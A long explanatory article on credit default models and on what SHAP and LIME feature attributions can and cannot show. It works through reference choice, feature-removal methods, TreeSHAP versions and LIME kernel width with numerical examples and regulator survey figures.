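# SHAP and LIME explanations of credit default models: what feature-importance rankings can and cannot show

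## Default models and the people who ask for explanations

A default model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period, often the next twelve months. Lenders commonly count a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days late. To build the model, a lender collects past loans whose outcomes it knows and describes each borrower by a set of features. These are the model's inputs, such as credit utilisation (the share of their card limits that a borrower has drawn) or the number of months since the last late payment. Training then adjusts the model so that its probabilities fit the known outcomes. For a new applicant, the lender enters the same features and gets back a probability of default, say 6%.

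For decades, lenders usually predicted default with a scorecard, a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Many now use machine-learning models, which tend to be more accurate but which nobody can read that way. To find out which features mattered to a prediction, lenders run a separate method on the finished model. The two best known are SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one applicant. Both give each feature a number, and people mostly read the numbers as a ranking. Lenders use these rankings to check their models, satisfy supervisors and give refused applicants a reason, but a ranking that serves one purpose can fail at another.

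### From a probability to a decision

A lender turns the probability of default, p, into a decision by setting a cutoff. Suppose a loan earns the lender £400 if the borrower repays and costs it £4,600 if the borrower defaults. The lender breaks even when (1 − p) × 400 = p × 4,600, which gives p = 8%. A lender that considered only expected profit would refuse everyone above 8%. Real cutoffs also depend on funding costs and on how much risk the lender wants to carry, and the lender can move the cutoff without changing the model.

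A lender with a cutoff of 8% approves an applicant whose predicted probability of default is 7.9% and declines one at 8.1%, even though the two predictions are almost identical. Explaining why the model gave the declined applicant 8.1% when a typical applicant gets 5% is different from explaining why she fell above the cutoff. The features that account for her score are not necessarily the ones that would have changed the decision.

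Lenders usually compare default models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of eventual defaulters the lender would refuse against the share of good borrowers it would refuse. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted probability of default than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives two defaulters probabilities of 12% and 5%, and three repayers 8%, 4% and 3%. It orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ordering would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ordering would give 1.

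AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants. If a lender halved every predicted probability of default, the AUC would not change, even though the model would now predict half as many defaults. AUC also gives no information about which features produced the ranking.

### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

Logistic regression, the model behind most scorecards, works on log-odds: the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. An applicant with a 10% probability of default has odds of 1 to 9 and log-odds of about −2.2. The model is a weighted sum on that scale:

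ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each feature x has one weight b, the same for every applicant. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles any applicant's odds of default, but the change in probability depends on the starting point. A probability of 2% rises to 3.9%, and one of 10% rises to 18.2%.

To make a scorecard, the lender cuts each feature into bands and converts the weights into points, often on a scale where 20 points double the odds of repayment. For example, a scorecard on that scale might give 55 points for utilisation below 30%, 35 for utilisation from 30% to 70%, and 15 for anything higher. An applicant at 80% would then score 40 points lower than an otherwise identical applicant at 20%, and have four times the odds of default. The points table fully describes how the model uses utilisation, so anyone who has the table can work out its effect.

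Even in a simple points-based model, how many points an applicant loses for utilisation depends on who they are compared with. An applicant in the middle band gets 20 points fewer than one in the best band and 20 more than one in the worst. The applicant or group chosen for the comparison is called the reference, and explanations of complex models also require one.

In gradient-boosted trees, a feature's effect depends on the rest of the application, so no single weight describes it. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of yes/no splits, such as whether utilisation is above 70% or whether they paid late in the last six months, and assigns a number to each final group. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and sums their numbers into log-odds. Because one split can follow another, high utilisation might add 0.9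 to the log-odds of someone who recently paid late and 0.2 to those of someone who never has. The effect of utilisation is also spread across several hundred trees, so it can't be looked up in one place.

A neural network computes weighted sums of the features, applies a non-linear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. It may have many thousands of weights, and after the first layer no weight corresponds to a single feature.

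Some models are easier to interpret than others, but this doesn't depend only on the type of model. A logistic regression with 400 overlapping features is hard for anyone to interpret, and a lender can make boosted trees easier to interpret by constraining them so that, for instance, an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) covered much of this range. Working with FinRegLab, a US non-profit research group, the researchers trained four baseline models on credit bureau records of American consumers from 2009 to 2017: a logistic regression, a small neural network with few features, a boosted-tree model built with XGBoost, and a large neural network with hundreds of features. Several technology companies added their own models, including an XGBoost model with constraints like the one on late payments.

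European supervisors held workshops in 2025 with 13 banks that use AI. In *AI's impact on banking*, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report that these banks rely mainly on tree-based models for credit scoring and use neural networks mostly for fraud detection. They warn against generalising from so small a sample. None of the 13 banks lets a model keep learning after deployment, so a model changes only when the bank decides to retrain or replace it.

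### The vocabulary of explanation

SHAP and LIME give post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method explains the model's output after the model has been trained. A lender could train boosted trees in January and first run SHAP on them in June. The scorecard above needs no separate method because the points it adds up already show how each input affects the score.

An attribution is the number that such a method assigns to a feature as its share in a prediction. Take an invented applicant whom a model puts at 12.5%, where a typical applicant gets 5%. On the log-odds scale the gap between them is 1.0, and a method might divide it like this:

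| Feature | Her value | Attribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 14 months | +0.8 |
| Credit utilisation | 85% | +0.6 |
| Late payments | none | −0.5 |
| Income | slightly below average | +0.1 |
| Total | | +1.0 |

This is a local explanation because it concerns one applicant's prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over many applicants. If the lender computed the same table for 50,000 people and averaged the size of each attribution, ignoring the signs, it might find that late payments affect the model's predictions most overall. In both cases, the feature ranking orders features by size. Late payments rank third for this applicant, but a reader who saw only the ranking could not tell that her clean record counts in her favour.

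Stability is how little an explanation changes in response to changes that should matter little or not at all. If the lender retrains the model on the same loans with a different random starting point, and utilisation falls from second to ninth in an applicant's ranking, the explanation is unstable. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. If the explanation gives utilisation a score of +0.6, but the model predicts a default probability of about 12.5% whatever utilisation the lender enters, that is a strong sign of low fidelity.

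An explanation has fidelity if it accurately describes how the model works, even if the model is bad. Blattner and colleagues judged explanation tools by fidelity, consistency (whether different tools pick out the same features) and usability (whether the information lets someone carry out a task, such as helping a consumer improve their chance of approval). A tool could do well on fidelity and consistency and still give the consumer nothing to act on.

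### How widely firms use these methods

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, published the most recent large survey in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators caution that the mix of firms and the scope of the survey changed between rounds, so the figures are at best a rough guide to the trend.

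*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reports that 81% of firms then using AI applied some explanation method, and more than half of firms applied three or more. Feature importance, a general label for global rankings, was the most common method, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. Gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, far more than any other type of model.

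Only 118 firms answered the survey, three quarters of them AI users, and it covered every use of AI from insurance pricing to IT support. A firm that runs SHAP only on its fraud alerts therefore counts towards the 64%. Firms may also have an explanation method without fully understanding their AI. In the same survey, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding. The Bank of England attributes this partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers.

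Evidence on credit alone is thinner. Deloitte's *Adoption of advanced machine learning techniques for IRB models* reproduces answers to a European Banking Authority consultation about the models banks use to calculate the capital they must hold against loans. Shapley values, which SHAP computes, were the most common explanation tool, at 40%. Deloitte describes this as a share of respondents, but 40% of the 14 respondents is not a whole number. All the published percentages give whole numbers on a base of 25, so they are probably shares of the tools that respondents mentioned. Either way, the figure comes from only a handful of institutions.

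### Who asks, and what they want to know

Authorities disagree about what an explanation is for. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), collects the official definitions of explainability. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD wants people affected by an outcome to be able to understand how the system arrived at it. An engineer could satisfy the US definition with a page of numbers that a refused borrower would not understand. Singh and colleagues found that the 13 banks in their study also define explainability in various ways. Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who is asking for the explanation.

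The developer, who builds the model, wants to know whether it contains an error, and a global ranking is good for finding one. Suppose the top feature is the number of calls from the collections department. Lenders make those calls after a borrower has missed payments, so the feature reveals the outcome in the training data and will be empty for every new applicant. The developer can catch this mistake without precise attributions, as long as the feature ranks near the top. But a ranking with no suspicious features doesn't rule out errors, because an error can also be in a feature that belongs at the top, such as an income field that mixes monthly and yearly figures.

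The validator, who reviews the model independently of its developers, and the supervisor, who oversees the bank from outside, want to know whether the model is sound. Familiar features at the top of a global ranking are some reassurance, but the ranking leaves out much of what soundness requires. It omits the direction of each feature's effect, so income could rank the same in a model that treats higher income as a risk as in a sensible one. It also doesn't show the overall level of risk. Subtracting 0.69 from every applicant's log-odds, including the typical applicant's, leaves every attribution in the table above unchanged, but the bank would then expect roughly half the defaults it should. Validators also have to consider how a model will behave when economic conditions change, which Blattner and colleagues treat as a separate task.

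A loan officer reviewing an application wants to know whether to trust the score. ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) suggests that this question matters in practice, because banks say their AI credit-scoring models support a human decision, except on small retail loans, where the decision is sometimes automatic. Some banks interpret the human role narrowly, in some cases limiting it to explaining the decision to a customer who asks. A local ranking can help an officer who has information that the model lacks. If income heads the list and the file shows £3,200 a year for a salaried engineer, a zero is probably missing. But the ranking gives no measure of confidence in the score, because the method divides up the prediction for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data just as it does for a typical one.

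The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her, and often what she can do about it. US law entitles her to the principal reasons. The global ranking doesn't explain the refusal of the applicant in the table, since it puts late payments first and she has none. Her local ranking is more useful, with a short credit history first and high utilisation second. If she asks what she can change, however, utilisation should come first, because she could pay down her cards this month, while only time will lengthen her credit history. If the model simply added up its effects, removing the 0.6 for utilisation would lower her predicted default probability from 12.5% to about 7.3%, under the 8% cutoff. Effects in a boosted-tree model do not simply add up, so the lender would have to run her application again with the lower balance to find the new probability.

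Blattner and colleagues reached a similar result when they tested products from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on three tasks: finding the reasons for a refusal, investigating whether a model disadvantages a protected group, and managing the risk that a model fails as conditions change. For each task, some tools identified relevant information about the model's behaviour, but no tool or approach did best on all three.

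## How SHAP and LIME produce an explanation

SHAP and LIME calculate different quantities, so they can rank the same applicant's features differently even when both are working properly. SHAP takes the difference between the applicant's prediction and a reference prediction and divides it among her features. LIME estimates how steeply the prediction rises or falls as her features change. Both methods also require the user to make several technical choices, which the ranking alone doesn't show.

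### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. A member's contribution often depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged that contribution over every possible order of joining. In SHAP, the features are the members and the prediction is their joint result.

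Suppose a model gives a 1% probability of default to a reference borrower with low utilisation, no late payments and a long credit history. An applicant has high utilisation, a recent late payment and a short history. Running the model on mixtures of the two records gives these results:

| Features taken from the applicant | Added to the reference log-odds |
|---|---|
| High utilisation | 1.0 |
| Recent late payment | 1.5 |
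| High utilisation and recent late payment | 3.5 |

A short history adds another 0.5 in every case. The applicant's full record therefore adds 4.0, which raises the probability of default from 1% to about 35%.

High utilisation alone adds 1.0 and a late payment alone adds 1.5, but together they add 3.5, which is 1.0 more than the sum of their separate effects. If utilisation is added before the late payment, it contributes 1.0 and the late payment contributes 2.5. If the late payment is added before utilisation, it contributes 1.5 and utilisation contributes 2.0. Each case covers half of the six possible orders, so averaging gives utilisation an attribution of 1.5 and the late payment 2.0, which splits the extra 1.0 equally between them. The short history gets 0.5, and the three attributions sum to 4.0.

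For n features, write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The attribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is what i adds to that set. For utilisation in the example, the sum is 1/3 × 1.0 (nothing else present), plus 1/6 × 1.0 (short history present), plus 1/6 × 2.0 (late payment present), plus 1/3 × 2.0 (both present), which gives 1.5 again.

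The case for this rule over any other way of sharing out the total rests on a uniqueness proof. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap between the prediction and the reference prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
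- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in those two.

Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list of conditions. They called efficiency "local accuracy" and relied on consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. Without consistency, a developer could make a model depend more on income and see income's attribution drop.

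Efficiency is also known as the additivity property, and it means that the attributions rebuild the prediction:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the reference prediction. In the example, −4.6 + 1.5 + 2.0 + 0.5 = −0.6, which is the applicant's log-odds. The terms add up to the model's prediction only on the scale used to calculate the attributions, here log-odds.

A feature's attribution can differ from the amount the score would fall if the feature changed. If the applicant's utilisation dropped to the reference level and nothing else changed, her log-odds would fall by 2.0, which is what utilisation adds when the late payment is already present. Her attribution for utilisation is only 1.5, because the average also includes orders in which utilisation is added before the late payment, when it adds less.

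The uniqueness proof assumes a given v(S), but a default model doesn't come with one. Someone has to define the model's output when some features are absent, which means choosing a reference and a way to fill in the absent features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares the options and finds that they give very different attributions. Each version satisfies the axioms for its own v(S), so the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

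### The reference

SHAP can compare a prediction with one reference applicant or with a group. With a single reference, the model's output for a set S of features is its prediction for a composite record, which takes the features in S from the applicant and the rest from the reference. With a group, the output is the average prediction over composites made with each member. Merrick and Taly (2019) proved in *The Explanation Game* that attributions against a group are the average of the attributions against each of its members. They concluded that an attribution always explains why this applicant got this score rather than the scores that the reference applicants got.

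In the example above, suppose the reference borrower also has a recent late payment. The late payment then gets zero, because both borrowers have one, while utilisation gets 2.0 and the short history 0.5. If half the reference group has a late payment and half doesn't, the attributions are the averages of the two cases: 1.75 for utilisation, 1.0 for the late payment and 0.5 for the short history. Utilisation now ranks first for the same applicant and model, although it ranked second against a borrower with a clean record.

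Merrick and Taly trained boosted trees with five features on loan data from Lending Club, an American online lender, and explained one borrower's score against two reference groups. The borrower had a high income but a score of 0.28, too high for approval. Compared with all applicants, whose average score was 0.14, the borrower's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. This is one borrower and a very small model, but it shows how a comparison with all applicants, including other rejected ones, can make a feature look irrelevant to a rejection. The choice of reference group therefore matters when a lender has to state its reasons for a denial.

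A group reference can also hide large effects. Merrick and Taly examined a second model, which predicted hourly bicycle rentals. For a prediction of 210 rentals, the average attribution to the hour of the day was only 3. Yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature against more than 60% of the individual references. Its attribution was strongly positive against some references and strongly negative against others, so the values mostly cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of attributions across references before relying on the mean.

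### What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with a missing value for a feature such as utilisation, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. When the replacement values come from a group of references, there are two main ways to choose them. The two give the same attributions only if the features are statistically independent, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, but credit features are almost never independent.

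Someone who draws the missing features independently takes them from a random member of the reference group, whatever the applicant's known features are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here E means an average over the reference group, x_S the applicant's known features, and X_rest the missing ones, drawn together from one reference record. The literature also calls this marginal or interventional removal. The alternative is to draw the missing features conditionally, from people who share the applicant's known features:

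v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Filling in removed features with conditional draws is also known as observational removal. If an applicant's known credit utilisation is 95%, independent draws take her late payments from any applicant's record, while conditional draws take them from the records of applicants with 95% utilisation, who tend to have more late payments.

Suppose a lender receives a late-payment flag from each of two credit bureaus, and the two flags always agree. The model adds 1 to the log-odds when the first bureau's flag is set and ignores the second. An applicant has the flag, which is so rare in the reference group that it barely changes the average prediction there.

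With independent draws, knowing the first flag adds 1. Knowing only the second adds nothing, because the first then comes from a random borrower, who almost certainly doesn't have it. The attributions are therefore 1 and 0. With conditional draws, knowing either flag reveals the other, since anyone with one has both. Whichever flag is added first gets the full 1 and the other gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each flag 0.5. The second flag gets half the credit even though the model's predictions don't depend on it.

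Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used an example of this kind in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for independent draws. They reason that a model's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the borrower's life. To find the effect of one input, we should therefore set it and leave the others as they would have been, which is what independent draws do. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with conditional draws in practice. They trained a linear model on diabetes data that used only three of its ten features, and the conditional method assigned importance to the other seven as well.

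The argument for conditional draws is that independent draws create impossible applicants. If an applicant has a card limit of £2,000 and a balance of £1,900, her utilisation is 95%. Replacing only the utilisation with another borrower's 10% makes the record contradict itself. The training data contained no such record, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary, and the attribution depends on that output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) repeats the warning that independent draws can mislead when features are highly correlated. It proposes a third method that accounts for how changing one feature would change others, but the user must first know the causal relationships.

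Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional draws but, because these are hard to calculate, assumed independence as an approximation. As a result, much of the software nominally based on their definition used independent draws. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should be defined with independent draws in the first place. Others still hold to the conditional definition. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for example, describes conditional values as the standard and leaves independent ones aside.

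Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that independent and conditional draws suit different questions. Independent draws show which inputs this particular model uses, while conditional draws show which features carry information about the prediction, whether or not the model uses them. To compare them, the researchers trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and set the top features to the population average one by one. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the independent ranking. For a logistic regression, though, an independent attribution is exactly the drop in log-odds from setting that feature to its average, so the independent ranking was bound to produce the faster fall. The test confirms what the method measures more than it shows that the method serves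 applicants better.

Conditional draws did better in the other test by Chen and colleagues, which used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes because it assigned some importance to genes that the model had left out in favour of a closely correlated one.

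For a lender explaining its own model's decision, independent draws work better because they give no credit to features the model ignores, which can't be why it gave a high score. These draws can still produce impossible records, but a lender can reduce the problem by drawing related features together. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) treats balance, limit and utilisation as one block, so that no composite record mixes one borrower's balance with another's utilisation.

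Conditional draws are also much harder to carry out, because few people in any dataset match an applicant on even a handful of features. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case, in which every value in the applicant's record is unique. Knowing any one feature then leaves only the applicant to average over, so whichever feature joins first gets the whole gap, and all features end up with equal attributions however the model works. Analysts avoid this by estimating the conditional distribution, for example by treating similar values as matches, but the attributions then depend on the estimate.

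Even with the same draws, an analyst can average either log-odds or probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a model whose log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4 once some features are missing. Averaging the log-odds gives 2. Averaging the probabilities, 50% and 98%, and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. Two analysts who explain the same model, one on each scale, will get different attributions.

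### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula requires the model's output for every set of features. With 3 features there are 8 sets, but with 30 there are more than a billion, and each set may require an average over hundreds of references. This makes it impractical to calculate the formula directly for a model of that size.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the attributions by sampling. It works on any model, since it needs only the model's outputs. For one applicant, the procedure is:

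1. Draw a sample of feature sets.
2. For each set, build composite records from the applicant and the references, run the model on them, and average the outputs.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these averages from which features were present, and force its coefficients to sum to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the reference prediction.

The coefficients are the estimated attributions. This works because of the weight that the regression gives to each set:

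w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of size |S|. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression on all the sets returns the exact Shapley values. The very small and very large sets get the most weight because they show most clearly what a feature does alone and what it adds to everything else. With 15 features, a set of one has about 1,700 times the weight of a set of seven. In the three-feature example, all the intermediate sets have equal weight, and the regression gives 1.5, 2.0 and 0.5, as before.

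Most of the computation goes into running the model. A lender that samples 2,000 sets and uses 100 references runs it 200,000 times to explain one applicant. Sampling also makes the answer approximate, and the original KernelSHAP came with no indication of how many samples were enough. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran the method 250 times on one prediction from an income dataset and found that almost all the error was random scatter rather than systematic bias. They showed how to estimate the remaining uncertainty and stop sampling once it is small enough. They also reduced the scatter by pairing every sampled set with its opposite, so that a set containing only utilisation and income comes with one containing every other feature. For their unbiased version, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as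 many.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for boosted trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presented it as a replacement for an older method that followed an applicant down each tree and credited every split in the order the tree made it. The older method fails the consistency condition because it considers only one order in which features can join. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) described the TreeSHAP algorithm in full in *Explainable AI for Trees*.

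TreeSHAP exploits the fact that a tree has only a limited number of final groups, or leaves. Instead of running the model on one feature set after another, it goes down each tree once and keeps count of what share of the sets of each size would lead to each leaf. Because of linearity, it can do this for one tree at a time and add up the results. The calculation is exact, so running it twice on the same model and applicant gives the same numbers. (Lenders with neural networks can't use it and need either KernelSHAP or an explainer built for such networks.)

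TreeSHAP has two versions, which handle missing features differently. The path-dependent version needs no reference group. When it reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees of depth 5 with 32 leaves each, that is 400,000 basic steps. The independent version draws missing features from R reference records, and its running time grows with T × R × L. With 100 reference records, the same model takes 1.6 million steps. Both versions are quick on an ordinary computer. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that reaching comparable precision by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time on one of their medical datasets, which had 333 features.

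The path-dependent version has a flaw that matters in credit. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), researchers at the US card issuer Discover, showed in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* that it can rank features differently for two trees that make exactly the same predictions. A small case shows why. Suppose 40% of borrowers have high utilisation, 40% have a recent late payment and 30% have both. Two trees each add 1 to the log-odds of borrowers with both and nothing to anyone else. The first tree splits on utilisation and then on late payments, and the second does the reverse. For an applicant with both, the attributions are:

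| Method | Utilisation | Late payment |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, utilisation split first | 0.525 | 0.175 |
| Path-dependent, late payment split first | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| Independent draws, either tree | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Conditional draws, either tree | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the first tree, when only the utilisation is known, the calculation reaches a split on late payments where 75% of the training records had one. When only the late payment is known, it starts at the utilisation split, where just 40% of records had high utilisation. The calculation therefore accounts for the correlation in only one direction, which depends on the order of the splits. Filom and colleagues proved that the path-dependent version does not in general approach either the independent or the conditional values, however much data there is. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) constructs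 two trees that make the same predictions but give one feature attributions of opposite sign.

The independent version doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the model's predictions. However, a small reference group makes its averages imprecise, and a large one slows the calculation. Two lenders who both report "TreeSHAP values" may mean different things, so readers need to know which version and reference group each lender used.

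### From local attributions to a global ranking

To get a global ranking from SHAP, analysts usually average the size of each feature's attribution over many applicants:

importance of feature j = (1/N) × Σ |φⱼ|, summed over N applicants

A feature's overall importance is the average of its attributions across applicants, ignoring their signs. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others could average out to about zero. For example, if utilisation gets +0.8 for one applicant and −0.6 for another, its importance over the two is 0.7.

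This average can be the same for a large effect on a few people and a small effect on many. Suppose a bankruptcy flag adds 3.0 to the log-odds of the 1% of applicants who have it and lowers everyone else's by 0.03. Its importance is about 0.06, so it ranks below a feature that moves every prediction up or down by 0.1, even though the flag multiplies the odds of default by about 20 for the people who have it. Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in a model of death risk trained on 14,407 Americans, where some medical tests ranked low overall but mattered greatly for the few people with abnormal results. They suggest plotting each person's attribution as a dot, instead of one bar per feature, to show rare large effects and their direction.

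The average also depends on which applicants it includes, so a ranking over all applicants can differ from one over only the refused applicants, whom lenders may want to know about. Closely related features can also rank lower because the attribution is split among them. If a model uses five versions of utilisation that each have an importance of 0.1, all five rank below an income feature with 0.3, even if together they move predictions by 0.5. An analyst can correct this by adding up the attributions of related features for each applicant before taking absolute values.

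A high-ranking feature moves predictions a lot, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Even a feature that makes predictions less accurate can rank first. To measure a feature's contribution to accuracy, an analyst must apply the Shapley formula to the model's errors instead of its predictions. Covert, Lundberg and Lee describe a method called SAGE that does this over a whole dataset.

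### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, in *Why Should I Trust You?* Their idea was that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still be simple in the neighbourhood of one applicant, much as a small stretch of a curve looks straight. LIME looks for the simple model g that best matches the complex model f near the applicant x. It does so by minimising:

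L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g matches f nearby, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of features. For a linear g, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over a set of artificial applicants z:

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The weight π(z), known as the proximity kernel, shrinks with the distance D between the artificial applicant and the real one:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

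The kernel width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. An artificial applicant at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME mostly on text and images, where they removed words or patches of a picture. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), from the University of Bologna and the Italian credit bureau CRIF, set out how it works on credit data in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*:

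1. LIME creates artificial applicants by drawing each feature from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the lender's data. It draws each feature separately, as if they were all independent.
2. It weights every artificial applicant by closeness to the real one, using the proximity kernel.
3. It runs the default model on each artificial applicant and records the prediction.
4. It rescales the features to standard deviations, so that income in pounds and utilisation in per cent become comparable.
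5. It selects a few features, usually with lasso, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of weak features to exactly zero. The user decides how many to keep.
6. It fits a weighted ridge regression to the selected features. Ridge regression pulls coefficients towards zero to limit the influence of chance patterns in the sample.

The coefficients from the last step are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.04 for utilisation means that, near this applicant, the predicted probability of default is about 4 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of utilisation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 artificial examples.

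The independent draws in step 1 create the same kinds of impossible borrowers as independent removal in SHAP. The normal distribution adds others, such as people with minus one late payment. The model's predictions for these borrowers still enter the regression, and the proximity kernel reduces their weight only if they are far from the applicant.

KernelSHAP and LIME both fit a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on altered records. Lundberg and Lee derived KernelSHAP by finding the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, so its coefficients need not add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and any reference output.

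SHAP attributions and LIME coefficients also measure different things. Suppose a model is linear in utilisation and an applicant's utilisation is exactly average. Her SHAP attribution for utilisation, computed with independent draws, is zero because the feature doesn't separate her from the average. Her LIME coefficient for utilisation is as large as anyone else's because changing her utilisation would change the prediction just as much. SHAP is therefore more useful for finding what sets her apart, and LIME for finding what her prediction is sensitive to.

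### Kernel width

The original LIME method doesn't specify how to choose the kernel width σ, and for an applicant near a threshold the choice can change the order of the features. For example, suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of default when utilisation is above 70% and otherwise ignores utilisation, and each extra standard deviation of income lowers the log-odds by 0.7. The applicant's utilisation is 66%, and one standard deviation of utilisation is 20 percentage points.

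To keep the sums short, let LIME explain log-odds, leave out the ridge penalty, and use artificial applicants with only six levels of utilisation: 46%, 56%, 64%, 68%, 76% and 86%, each combined with the same range of incomes centred on the applicant's own. Only 76% and 86% are above the threshold. The levels lie evenly on both sides of 66%, so the coefficient for utilisation is Σπdy / Σπd², where d is the distance from the applicant in standard deviations and y is the amount that the model adds for utilisation. The results for three kernel widths are:

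| Kernel width (standard deviations) | Utilisation | Income | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.70 | Income |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | −0.70 | Utilisation |
| 2.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 | Income |

With the narrowest kernel, nearly all the weight falls on the applicants at 64% and 68%, where the model's output doesn't depend on utilisation, so the coefficient is zero. A width of 0.5 brings in the applicants at 76%, just across the threshold, and LIME fits a steep line through the jump. At a width of 2.0, distant applicants count almost as much as near ones, so the line also has to fit the flat stretches on both sides of the jump, and its slope falls.

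Each coefficient correctly describes the best line for its neighbourhood. The line from the narrowest kernel also matches the model perfectly where it applies, but it doesn't show that this applicant's risk score will jump if her utilisation rises by slightly more than four points, which is what she would most need to know. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the artificial applicants and showing users the result. Here, that would reveal the poor fit of the two wider kernels, but it would show a perfect fit for the narrowest.

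The number of features affects the neighbourhood too. In data with many features, the nearest and farthest points lie at almost the same distance from any applicant, so the kernel gives them similar weights and the explanation stops being local. LIME calculates these distances before it selects features, so limiting the explanation to a few features doesn't help. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to boosted trees with 100 credit features, many coefficients were low and almost all the features looked equally important, although the model predicted well. They recommend that lenders who want to use LIME reduce the number of features before building the model. They also point out that LIME draws new artificial applicants on every run, so two explanations of the same prediction can differ even when the kernel width stays the same.

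## Applying the methods to neural network credit models

TreeSHAP doesn't work on neural networks, so a lender that uses one must choose among several approximations, which can produce different rankings. Which ones suit a network depends partly on its input data.

### Tables, monthly histories and transactions

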